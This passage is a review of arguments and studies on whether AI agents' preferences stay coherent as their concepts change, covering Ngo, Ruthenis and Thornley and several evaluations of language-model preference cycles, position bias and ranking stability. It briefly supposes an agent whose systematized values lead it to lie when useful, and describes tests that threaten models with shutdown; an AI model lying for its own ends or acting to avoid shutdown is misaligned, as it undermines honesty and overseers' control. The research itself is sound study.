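The stone buyer that paid $60 to get back its own jadeite looks inconsistent only if the trades were worth nothing to it. If it enjoys trading, it spent $60 on three trades it enjoyed, and its choices fit a utility function that counts trades as well as stones. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that there is no principled way to distinguish predictably losing money from predictably spending it, because the distinction depends on which outcomes the agent's utilities cover. Similarly, an agent that turns down a bet it is sure to win may be incoherent, or it may dislike betting enough to give up the money.

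### When a better concept removes an excuse

Ngo thinks some of the preferences that make odd behaviour look coherent will be hard to keep once an agent understands the world better, so he doesn't conclude that coherence is an empty requirement. In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), he imagines an agent that avoids exploitation by refusing to deal with "Dutch bookies", people who offer sure-loss bets. The rule works while the agent thinks betting happens only at a bookmaker's. But every decision under uncertainty is a kind of bet, including ordering a block of stone that might crack. Once the agent understands this, it can't refuse all bets, and it needs some other reason to refuse only the ones bookmakers offer.

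Levy's way out of the money pump, never trading with the same dealer again, can also fail when an agent's concepts change. A buyer that comes to see its suppliers, customers and carvers as trading partners will find the same cycle in its dealings with them. The change could therefore bring coherence pressure back to an agent that had escaped it.

One reader objected that betting is still a good category. Buying groceries carries little risk and a moderate reward, unlike a night at the casino, and a person can understand decision theory and still disapprove of gambling. This refutes the claim that a better ontology must abolish the old value. But an agent that relied on a rule against gambling for protection is still vulnerable, because sure losses can happen outside casinos.

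Ngo also argues that the same mistake causes larger losses in a larger world. If two investors care only about wealth and one discounts the future by an extra percentage point a year, the more patient one may be twice as rich after a century, but about 20,000 times as rich after a millennium. A steady discount rate isn't inconsistent, so the example shows only how losses grow, but losses from real inconsistencies grow in the same way. A buyer that expects its workshop to close next month has little reason to repair a cycle in its preferences, but it has much more reason if it learns that the workshop will run for fifty years.

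Ngo gives one example of new concepts bringing values together and one of new concepts driving them apart. In the first, an egoist accepts the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree, and so no longer has a single "future self" to care about. A reasonable egoist might then start to care about people who are partly continuous with them, which moves them closer to a utilitarian. In the second, two people who both refuse to coerce others come to think of themselves as made up of subagents with different aims, and they then disagree about whether forcing yourself to do something is also coercion.

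Both examples compare different people's values, whereas coherence concerns a single agent's preferences. But one person could also extend "coercion" in both ways, condemning self-discipline one day and relying on it the next. This is the same fault as switching between two translation maps, and it can produce cyclic preferences.

### Value systematization

Ngo gives a fuller account of how values might become coherent in *Value systematization* (2023). He defines value systematization as the process of an agent learning to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. He compares this to the history of science, where Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity. His clearest example for values is utilitarianism, which starts from ordinary moral intuitions and replaces most of them with a concern for total welfare.

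One argument for the unification hypothesis is that separate rules don't settle conflicts between them. An assistant with ten rules has 45 pairs that might conflict, and it needs a ruling for each pair that does. If all ten rules turn out to be special cases of one principle, the assistant can use that principle to settle the conflicts.

Ngo expects training to favour values that are simple to represent with the concepts an agent already uses for prediction, so changing those concepts can change which values are favoured. If the stone buyer acquires the concept of expected profit in order to predict what dealers will charge, valuing expected profit then adds almost no complexity. Conceptual change can also make an old value harder to represent. Ngo's example is "doing what God wants", which is a strange thing to value if you don't believe in any gods.

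Ngo calls the opposing force conservatism, the tendency to preserve existing values. In a neural network, it could arise because training changes the weights in small steps, or because early layers are harder to change than later ones. Developers might also add it deliberately, since a model whose core values kept shifting would be unreliable. Ngo expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people, because they have more capacity and data and so less need to simplify. If so, their existing values would be more likely to carry over to a new world model.

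Greater coherence can also come from losing values. Ngo describes what he calls value concretization, in which an AI learns to value acquiring resources and is then trained where money is the only resource. Valuing money alone earns just as much reward, so the broader value may disappear. An agent that had dropped all but one of its values would have no conflicts left between them, and its cycle rate would fall as it would after successful unification. Systematization can also discard values. Someone who prizes honesty might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful.

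Ngo agrees that all this is very speculative. He had no examples of high-level systematization in AI systems, even for beliefs. His closest example was grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize to new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. People don't systematize everything either. He points out that we rarely feel any urge to systematize our tastes in food.

### Ruthenis's replies

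Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, replied that an agent has no reason to make the switch. If it values X, Y and Z for their own sake, discovering a simple principle W that generates all three would not change what it values. It might use W as a shortcut, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. It would replace them with W only if its preference for simplicity could outweigh them.

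Ruthenis thinks apparent systematization is usually translation between levels of description. A world model can describe people, the groups they form and the economy they work in. As in de Blanc's method, an agent can give each higher-level state the average utility of the lower-level states it makes likely.

An agent might care only whether Alice and Bob have jobs, and value each job at 10. If the economy grows, Alice has a 90% chance of a job and Bob 70%, so growth is worth 9 + 7 = 16. If the economy shrinks, their chances are 60% and 40%, so a shrinking economy is worth 6 + 4 = 10. The agent will work for growth and may look as if it cares about everyone, but it would abandon growth at once if a shrinking economy were better for Alice and Bob.

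Ruthenis imagines an agent that has had a perfect world model from the start and so, unlike de Blanc's agent, has never revised it. This agent would still translate its values into more abstract terms, but the translated values would remain means to its original ends. People also come to value the abstractions for their own sake, which Ruthenis attributes to the way human values keep changing throughout life.

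Translation of this kind preserves coherence as long as the agent keeps the results up to date. If Alice and Bob move to a trade that does better in recessions, the stored preference for growth is out of date. An agent that uses the stored preference for some choices and a fresh calculation for others can end up with cyclic preferences. Ngo makes the related point in the exchange that an agent that stores strategies and forgets to update them may look as if it had systematized its values when it hadn't.

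In a separate discussion, Ruthenis went further, suggesting that real values survive any change of ontology intact. We didn't stop valuing people when we learned that they are made of atoms. A child who comes home and finds that his mother hasn't baked the promised cake still values cake, and a believer who loses faith in God might still value God. If a value does seem to vanish, Ruthenis thinks that it was only a means to something else, or that the agent really cared about something that accompanied it.

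Other participants doubted that this covers every case. One described a robot that cares only about conscious experience and learns that nothing in its universe, itself included, can have any. Ruthenis accepted that such a robot would find its universe worthless. Its preferences would still be coherent, because a utility function that assigns zero to every available outcome contains no cycles, but they would no longer guide any choice. Fully unified values carry this risk because they all depend on one concept. An agent with ten separate values would probably lose only some of them.

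Ruthenis also wondered whether robustness to ontology shifts might be what defines a value. If so, no revision could destroy a value, but only because any preference that a revision destroyed wouldn't count as one. The definition leaves open how consistently the agent chooses while it works out which of its preferences were values.

### How far the two sides agreed

Ngo replied that the lower level often doesn't survive the discovery of the higher one. Before Darwin, people thought that organisms were well fitted to their environments, but the idea was vague and mixed up with theology. Evolutionary theory changed what "fitted" meant, and people realised that the old concept had never been properly specified. Similarly, someone with two moral rules may have no settled way to handle conflicts between them until a broader principle provides one.

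Ruthenis answered that people with conflicting rules still act. He proposed treating each rule as a utility function and letting the agent maximise the sum, u₁ + u₂. Ngo thought this misdescribed people who live by rules. They may believe that it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley, wrong to push someone onto the tracks, and morally irrelevant whether one uses a lever or one's hands. He argued that converting the rules into numbers doesn't solve the problem, because the outcome of a conflict then depends on numbers that the rules barely determine.

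Suppose an agent has one rule against lying and another against revealing secrets. When it must break one of them, it lies if lying scores −5 and revealing a secret scores −6. If lying scores −8 instead, it reveals the secret. As long as the rules never conflict, both sets of scores lead to the same behaviour. If the agent's scores were fixed all along, it has coherent preferences even though no conflict has revealed them. If it makes up new scores for each conflict, its choices can form cycles.

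Ruthenis also imagined someone who wants a particular gear in a machine to turn once a minute and then learns what the whole machine does. The new knowledge seems to give them no reason to want anything different. Ngo suggested several ways the value could still change. The gear might wear down and raise the question of what counts as the same gear, or the person might realise that they cared about whichever gear drives the piston. Ruthenis classed such cases as correcting a mistake or discovering what one had valued all along.

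Ngo eventually narrowed his position to two conditional claims. Agents will systematize their values to the extent that they value simplicity, and also to the extent that they have an incomplete ontology and want well-defined preferences across a wide range of situations. Ruthenis accepted that systematization could happen but thought it mattered less than translation, because it required a strong preference for simplicity, and he doubted that even people have one.

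The main remaining disagreement is therefore how strong the drive is. Another commenter asked why an agent would treat unresolved conflicts as a problem at all, when people often follow whichever value feels stronger at the moment. Grace's coherence pressure is one answer, since an agent that acts this way may suffer losses from the resulting cycles. But this explains the drive only where the losses are large enough to notice.

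Another commenter pointed out that an agent can settle conflicts without finding a general principle, by adding exceptions such as "in this situation, rule X wins over rule Y". Chess players improve partly by adding more and more exceptions to their simple rules about the value of pieces. How an agent became coherent may therefore affect what happens when its world model changes. An agent with hundreds of exceptions written in old concepts would have to translate each one, as the reset hypothesis supposes, whereas an agent with a single principle would have only that to translate.

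### Learning without integrating

The case for scattering comes from a 2026 online discussion about whether more intelligent systems become more of a "hot mess". The participants used "coherence" to mean how well all of a mind's parts and activities work together, which is broader than having consistent preferences. One participant argued that this coherence can fall as ability rises. Someone who learns a textbook's theorems superficially can solve the problems in the book, but may not see how the theorems relate to the rest of mathematics or when else to use them. Similarly, an infant with perhaps five possible actions directs them well towards food and sleep, while an adult can do far more but coordinates those abilities less well.

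The same participant proposed distinguishing relative from absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well an agent coordinates its parts compared with what small rearrangements of those parts could achieve. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together at all. Google is far more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees, so it has gained absolute coherence, but it probably wastes more of what its parts could do and so has less relative coherence.

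The difference matters for preferences because the cycle rate is a relative measure. Suppose the stone buyer ranks five kinds of stone perfectly, so none of the ten triples forms a cycle. It then learns about five kinds of glass and ranks those perfectly too, but flips a coin to choose between a stone and a glass. There are now 120 triples, and 100 of them contain both materials. On average, a quarter of those 100 form cycles, which puts the overall cycle rate at about 21%. The buyer still ranks the stones perfectly and has twice as many consistent comparisons as before, so the overall rate would again make carry-over look like a reset.

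Another participant replied that unintegrated knowledge is less harmful than parts that work against each other. A half-understood theorem helps less than it could, but it doesn't damage what someone already knew. Their example of real incoherence was a person who repeatedly makes and abandons the same commitment without changing their approach. Unintegrated knowledge is more like a gap in an agent's preferences, while the broken commitments are more like a cycle.

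A third view was that absolute coherence must grow with capability, at least in the systems that AI companies want to build. Solving a new problem requires a long chain of inferences that stays on track, and the companies train for that. This doesn't show that relative coherence must grow as well. A capable agent may also tolerate inconsistency, because its effort is limited and it may gain more by acting on its present preferences than by first making them consistent. The participant who suggested this added that agents with very large or unlimited aims would have more reason to make their preferences consistent early, because the benefits would last longer.

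### Thornley's objection

Most of these arguments assume that a capable agent has some reason to repair its inconsistencies. Writers on AI safety have often defended that assumption by citing theorems that they say prove an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the cited theorems and found that none of them proves this claim about expected utility.

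The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility function exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and continuity. It isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are supposed to show that agents whose preferences violate the axioms will pursue dominated strategies, but Thornley points out that these arguments aren't theorems, because they rely on substantive assumptions about how the agent will behave.

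His main example is completeness. Say the buyer can't compare jadeite with nephrite, even with $20 added to either one. A dealer offers to swap the buyer's jadeite for nephrite, and then offers the jadeite back for the nephrite plus $20. The buyer has no preference against either trade, so it might accept both and end up $20 poorer. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this form in 1997.

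Thornley replies that the buyer doesn't have to accept. It can follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It turned down the jadeite when it took the nephrite, so it now refuses to end up with the jadeite and $20 less. Refusing doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it never preferred the jadeite minus $20 to the nephrite.

A buyer with cyclic preferences cannot escape this way. If it prefers jadeite to nephrite, nephrite to agate and agate to jadeite, then whichever of the three it picks, it leaves behind one it prefers. Thornley's proof that his policy never conflicts with an agent's preferences therefore assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive. It also assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them.

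In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson disagrees and finds a compelling argument for completeness, as well as for transitivity and independence. But Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions assume the agent's preferences are already complete. If the argument for completeness fails, the others don't apply as they stand to an agent with incomplete preferences. A revision to the world model that left gaps in an agent's preferences could therefore also weaken the case for coherence pressure on the preferences it does have.

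Critics of Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* replied that the theorems clearly exist and that completeness is a reasonable condition. They also asked for an example of a useful system with incomplete preferences. The first reply is partly about wording, since Thornley accepts the theorems and denies only that they prove what people said they did. One of his defenders answered the second by asking why anyone should expect completeness when preferences can be incomplete in so many ways. The request for an example is harder to dismiss, because showing that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation doesn't show that training would produce one or that it would perform well.

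### What gaps cost after a revision

An agent that avoids money pumps can still miss free gains. Suppose the buyer owns one block of jadeite and one of nephrite, and can't compare the two minerals even when $50 is added to one of them. One dealer offers a block of nephrite and $30 for its jadeite. Later, another offers a block of jadeite and $30 for a block of nephrite. If the buyer keeps what it has whenever it can't compare, it refuses both offers. Accepting both would have left it with one block of each mineral and an extra $60.

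A buyer that put any definite figure on the difference in value between the minerals would have accepted at least one offer. If it were indifferent between them, it would have accepted both, without needing to know that the second was coming. The buyer with gaps in its preferences could also have avoided the loss if it had known about both offers, because Thornley's policy would have ruled out refusing both. He argues that when an agent lacks such knowledge, we can blame the loss on its ignorance rather than its preferences. That is a fair defence of the agent's rationality, but a training signal that rewards profit would still favour the buyer with complete preferences.

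An agent that has just revised its concepts is especially likely to lack that knowledge, and it may also need to translate the policy into its new concepts. Suppose the buyer turned down a block labelled "jade" before it knew about the two minerals, and is now offered a stone that it likes less than jadeite but can't compare with nephrite. Whether the policy forbids the stone depends on which mineral the block was, and the buyer may have no record of that.

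Gaps therefore harm an agent, but usually less than cycles do. A dealer can take money from a cyclic buyer again and again, while a buyer with gaps can avoid this and mainly loses by missing opportunities. Missed opportunities are also harder to notice than lost money, so both training and the agent's own reasoning may be slower to close gaps than to remove cycles. After several revisions, an agent might have few cycles left but a growing number of options it can't compare.

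The small-bonus test that distinguishes a gap from indifference could help detect this. Raising the bonus until the buyer's choices settle would measure the gap, and repeating the test some time after the revision would show whether the gap is closing.

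## How consistent the preferences of finished language models are

Language models are easier to study than stone buyers because a researcher can give one model thousands of choices and repeat any of them. Since 2025, several groups have done this with fully trained models. The groups disagree about how consistent the models' preferences are, partly because they count different things as inconsistency.

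### Forced choices and fitted utilities

Researchers usually measure a model's preferences by making it choose between options. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. A model's answer can vary between runs and depend on which option comes first, so they asked each question several times in each order, usually ten. A model that picks the kayak in 15 of 20 answers counts as preferring it with a probability of 75%.

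500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. To save queries, a program chose which pairs to ask about next, favouring pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value and had appeared in few comparisons.

The next step is to fit a random-utility model to the answers. Models of this kind assume that an outcome's value to the chooser varies a little from one choice to the next. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues used, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, each outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then:

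P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the stone buyer's mean utility is 1.2 for jadeite and 0.4 for nephrite, with a variance of 0.5 for each. The fraction is 0.8/1, and Φ(0.8) is about 0.79, so the buyer should choose jadeite 79% of the time. Several later studies use the Bradley–Terry model, which is similar but gives each option only a score, without its own variance.

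To test whether a model has coherent preferences, researchers can fit utilities to some of its comparisons and check how well they predict the rest. Fitting utilities isn't enough by itself, because a computer can fit them to any set of answers, however erratic. Mazeika and colleagues found that, across 23 models, these predictions were more accurate for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge that they used to measure capability. Cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, were also rarer in more capable models, and in the largest models they made up less than 1% of sampled triples. A chooser with one hidden ranking would have to follow it about 99% of the time to produce so few cycles. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities also stayed much the same when the questions were in another language, contained typing errors or used different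 labels for the options.

Some results connect a model's values to its world model. In larger models, the utility of "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by each candidate's chances, although the question gave no probabilities. The researchers also examined short chains of events in which one state makes another more likely, such as hard work leading to a promotion. Larger models valued the earlier states roughly in proportion to the value of the states they lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers redid the calculation with unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. If these values depend on what a model believes about causes, a change in its world model should change many of its preferences without making them inconsistent.

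A cycle rate below 1% is weaker evidence of consistency than it may seem, though, because the outcomes differ so much in value. Even a careless chooser would rank $500,000 above a kayak and a kayak above an asteroid impact. A list of similar options would be a harder test, because that is where most cycles arise.

### Position bias

Some models tend to pick the first option, or the second, whatever the options are. Mazeika and colleagues saw this position bias mostly where a model had no clear preference. In such cases GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly towards "B". They concluded that always giving the same letter is a way for models to express indifference when they aren't allowed to say "neither". Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and in many models it made the fitted utilities predict new choices much better.

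That is good evidence that the two options lie close together in the model's ranking. A researcher would still need the small-bonus test to tell indifference from a gap.

Position bias can also make two measures of coherence give opposite results for the same model. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If a researcher asks about each pair once, in a random order, the model's choices will look random, and about a quarter of all triples will form cycles. If the researcher asks about each pair in both orders and averages the answers, every pair will come out at 50–50. The model will then seem indifferent between all the options, which is perfectly coherent.

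Wang and colleagues randomized the order of the options and counted cycles in the raw choices, so position bias raises their cycle rates. They tested 20 models from ten providers. One set of options consisted of 200 questions in the style of the website Quora, in ten categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. Another consisted of 180 work tasks from GDPval, a benchmark based on real occupations. These options are closer in value than kayaks and asteroids, and each choice had at least one consequence for the model, because it had to carry out the task it chose.

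On the Quora questions, more capable models had lower cycle rates. The correlation between the logarithm of the cycle rate and an index of capability was r = −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect downward line and 0 no linear relation. Capability accounts for a little under half of the variation. The researchers then removed models with a strong position bias, meaning those that would choose one position at least 76% of the time between equally attractive options. Among the 14 remaining models, the correlation was −0.60, but the correlation between their ranks on the two measures fell to −0.43, which could easily be due to chance. On the GDPval tasks, 13 models remained and the correlation was only −0.25, also too weak to distinguish from no trend.

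The most extreme case was Llama 3.3 70B, an older Meta model. On the GDPval tasks, its bias multiplied the odds of choosing the first option by 257. A few weak models like this one could produce much of the apparent trend.

Wang and colleagues still prefer the results for all 20 models, arguing that cyclic choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That seems right when the concern is exploitation. A dealer who knew that the stone buyer always took the first stone listed could lead it through a cycle of choices just by reordering the list. But position bias isn't a conflict between values, and losing an old concept wouldn't obviously create or remove it. The results without the strongly biased models are therefore more informative about whether values survive a conceptual revision, and they give only weak support to the idea that consistency rises with capability.

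### Making one option gradually better

A model may rank a fixed list consistently and still respond oddly when one of the options improves. To test this, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, turned outcomes from the 2025 list into "ladders" of seven versions, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. For the stone buyer, a ladder might run from a badly cracked block of jadeite to a flawless one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people flagged those that needed revision, and GPT-5.5 checked whether the steps were in a clear order. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

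The researchers compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed statements from outside it, asking the model to choose between the two 20 times per pair. As the steps get better, a model should never become less likely to choose them over a given statement. Plotting that likelihood across the steps gives a seven-point curve for each ladder and statement. The main measure, strict monotonicity, is the percentage of these curves that never fall, so a curve that drops from 50% to 48% at a single step fails.

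Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the curves passed. Seven different numbers in random order would pass once in 5,040 times, so the models were clearly responding to the improvements. If the six steps between versions were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of steps went up or stayed level.

Unclear ladders are unlikely to explain most of the failures. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. A model could therefore prefer flawless jadeite to ordinary jadeite, ordinary jadeite to agate, and agate to flawless jadeite. A test that used only the original list of outcomes would miss this preference cycle.

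Strict monotonicity has two weaknesses as a test. A curve with a tiny dip fails just as a completely reversed one does, and a curve that never moves passes. GLM-4.5 Base, a model trained only to predict text, has the lowest score, 10.1%. The researchers read its choices from exact probabilities, so even a minute dip counted as a failure, but a steadily rising curve fitted its choices almost as well as those of any other model. Without GLM-4.5 Base, the average score is 62.8%.

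Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its curves were notably flat, and it had the smallest share of curves with a statistically clear upward trend (58%). Flat curves provide no evidence that a model responds consistently to improvements, though they can be reasonable. Someone choosing between a higher salary and saving a life may choose the life however high the salary gets.

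*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) also varied what was at stake. In its games, a model tries to earn points but faces a penalty, such as being shut down, if it earns the maximum. A coherent player should give up the maximum once the penalty is severe enough, and should keep doing so as the penalty increases. The study covered 48 combinations of model and type of stake. The size of the stake made a statistically significant difference in 23 of them, and only five showed what the study counts as meaningful coherence. However, a model may not take such threats seriously, which is one reason to prefer tests where it chooses between tasks and then has to do the one it chose.

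### Reasoning and size

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without reasoning, the text a model produces before it answers. The table gives the percentage of curves that never fell.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
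| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size. The smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and the middle-sized model did best in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, might make the small model's values more coherent than the larger model's.

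Outside that family the gains were small, and GLM-4.5-Hybrid was less consistent when it reasoned. So the evidence that reasoning helps a lot comes mainly from three related models. The prompt also changed, because the reasoning versions were told to think the question through.

Reasoning might make models' preferences more consistent by reducing position bias. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the average bias on the GDPval tasks would lead models that never reasoned to choose their favoured position about 92% of the time between equally good options. The figure was about 64% for models that could reason, but these were different models, mostly newer and more capable.

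Reasoning seemed to add least where consistency was lowest. On ladders about life and species, the average score was 68% without reasoning and 89% with it, while on personal freedom it was 38% and 39%. Ajayi and colleagues infer that reasoning brings out a ranking the model already has rather than creating one. The two averages cover partly different models, and there were only four ladders on life and species and three on personal freedom, so this inference is tentative. If it is right, a model that revised its concepts mid-conversation could use reasoning to recover an old ranking that still applied, but reasoning would help less with options it had never ranked.

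### One ranking, several rankings or none

When a model gives different answers to the same question, it may be following one ranking unreliably or switching between several. These possibilities require different tests, which can give conflicting results. The percentages below come from an example in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), applied here to two stone buyers.

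| | Jadeite over nephrite | Nephrite over agate | Jadeite over agate | Do majority choices fit one ranking? | Could it be switching between rankings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% | No | Yes |
| Buyer 2 | 100% | 100% | 50% | Yes | No |

Buyer 1 usually chooses jadeite over nephrite, nephrite over agate and agate over jadeite, so its majority choices form a cycle. But it might be following a consistent ranking each time, if the ranking can change between choices. Suppose that before each choice it draws one of five slips of paper at random and follows the ranking written on it. Two slips have the ranking "jadeite, nephrite, agate", and the other three have "nephrite, agate, jadeite", "agate, jadeite, nephrite" and "agate, nephrite, jadeite". This would produce the percentages in the table.

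Buyer 2's majority choices are compatible with the ranking "jadeite, nephrite, agate", since its 50–50 split between jadeite and agate doesn't count against it. But the buyer can't be switching between rankings. Every ranking that puts jadeite above nephrite and nephrite above agate also puts jadeite above agate, so the buyer would choose jadeite over agate every time.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* argues that many language models are like Buyer 1. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, compared 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, people whom a self-driving car might have to sacrifice, the populations of US cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. The researchers varied the wording and the order, and labeled the options with random letters. The models' choices did not fit a single ranking with independent noise, even when the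 wording and order stayed the same. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The researchers then fitted a model that allows up to five rankings, each with its own probability. On pairs left out of the fitting, it usually predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains for half-lives and the car dilemmas. The number of rankings varied widely. On the car dilemmas, the fit used nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, one for Gemma 4 31B, and three for human answers.

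A model that produces several different rankings doesn't always have several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in some of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The cause was confusion about a fact, which produces the same kind of inconsistency as conflicting values. A model that had only partly learned a new fact might also produce inconsistent rankings.

Switching between rankings also doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B's choices on the car dilemmas required only one ranking, but they still departed from it by more than independent noise would produce. One limitation of the study is that noise may be correlated across comparisons, which its method cannot distinguish from switching.

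Wasson and colleagues found even less evidence of switching. They asked five models, all without reasoning, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and care for others' physical well-being, each at six levels of severity. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 complete sets of choices per model, or 60 in all. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output, which avoided random variation between runs.

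Majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. If coin flips decided every pair among seven options, the results would fit a ranking only about once in 400 times, so the models' choices were far from random. But a model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2. Switching between rankings could explain the choices in just 13 sets.

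This doesn't contradict the finding that several rankings predict choices better than one. A mixture of rankings can approximate the choices better than a single ranking without fitting them exactly, and the test Wasson and colleagues used requires an exact fit.

Their most worrying result is that presenting the same pairs the other way round changed the model's ranking, or the places where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, xAI's Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation, but with the order reversed, Grok ranked it second least serious.

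When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all severities and both orders, most of this disorder disappeared. Four of the five models now had a single ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, however, averaging produced a consistent ranking that matched none of the rankings in that model's separate sets.

Mazeika and colleagues also averaged, but only over repeated answers and the two orders of the same question. Their low cycle rates therefore describe a model's average tendencies and may not describe its behaviour in any one conversation.

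### Consistent order, unstable strength

A model can rank options consistently even if irrelevant details affect how strong its preferences are. The clearest evidence comes from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), which tested 12 models on choices between investment portfolios described only by expected return and risk. All 12 were risk-averse, to different degrees.

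Their transitivity test measures how often a model that prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Coin flips would score 0.5. After a correction for position bias, the scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for four models. The models also always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.

The models did much worse on two other tests. In one, Buchanan and Foster offered the same portfolio as both A and B. A model should choose each half the time, which would score 1, but nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1 because they nearly always picked the same letter. This doesn't harm the user, because the two options are identical.

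The other test adds a third portfolio that is clearly worse than both of the original ones. This should not change the odds of choosing A over B, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives (which differs from the independence condition for gambles in expected-utility theory). Gemma 4 31B had the lowest average score, 0.122, although it scored 0.968 for transitivity. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean that adding the third portfolio had changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15.

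The independence score penalizes models with strong preferences more, because it measures the absolute change in the log odds. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score, 0.920, but also the weakest preferences. A given difference in value between two portfolios moved its choices about forty times less than it moved Gemma's. Llama's higher score therefore doesn't show that the smaller model is more rational.

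High transitivity is also easier with portfolios than with moral violations. A model can compare two numbers by the same rule every time, as the stone buyer could once it had fixed weights for colour, toughness and size. Moral violations have no such numbers, which may be why so many of the moral rankings were unstable.

### Incoherence as a share of error

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses "incoherence" in a different sense, which has nothing to do with rankings. It asks whether a model that makes mistakes makes the same mistake every time. The study splits a model's average error on a task into bias, the part that stays the same when the model tries again, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

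incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right price for a block of stone is $10. One assistant gives $13 every time. Its bias is 3 and its variance is 0, so its incoherence is 0. Another gives $7 half the time and $13 the other half. It is right on average, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 9 and its incoherence is 1. Both have an average squared error of 9.

The study found that as models spent longer reasoning and acting, a larger share of their errors came from variance. The effect of model size depended on the task, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

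This is compatible with the evidence that reasoning makes preferences more consistent, because the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose more reasoning cuts an assistant's squared bias from 9 to 1 and its variance from 1 to 0.5. Its total error falls from 10 to 1.5 and its answers become steadier, but its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 10% to 33%. Measuring incoherence also requires a correct answer or a target, and a preference between two kinds of stone may have neither. A model could have a perfectly transitive ranking and still make highly variable errors in pursuing what it ranks first.

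### What a comparison between models can reveal

Larger models have learned more than smaller ones and presumably have different world models. If every new concept did lasting damage to an agent's preferences, larger models should be less consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found that they were more consistent, and Wang and colleagues found the same pattern less clearly. On the ladders, consistency neither rose nor fell steadily with size. These results count against a version of the reset hypothesis in which the damage builds up and nothing repairs it.

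These studies provide little evidence about the version in which an agent loses its coherence each time it revises its world model and then regains it. Developers usually train small and large models separately, so comparing them doesn't show how one model changes as it learns. None of the studies examined a single model before and after a change in its concepts. A finished model would look the same whether its cycle rate had fallen smoothly to 2% or had reached 2% after several collapses in coherence.

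The options also limit the comparison because they cover everyday subjects, such as kayaks and relationship advice, that both small and large models can interpret. If a large model had revised its concepts in a specialized field and its preferences there were inconsistent, these options wouldn't reveal it. A better comparison would include options that only the larger model can tell apart.

Larger models also tend to be trained differently after the text-prediction stage. Wang and colleagues had no access to versions of their models from before this later training, so they couldn't tell which stage had produced the preferences. A larger model might be more consistent because it has a better world model, more training on how to answer questions, or less position bias.

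Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities of different models become more alike as the models become more capable. If conceptual revisions replaced an agent's ranking with an arbitrary new one, one might expect capable models to drift apart. But the researchers suspect that overlapping training data causes the similarity. Such data could lead models to the same values even if their preferences had broken down repeatedly along the way.

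## How preferences change over the course of training

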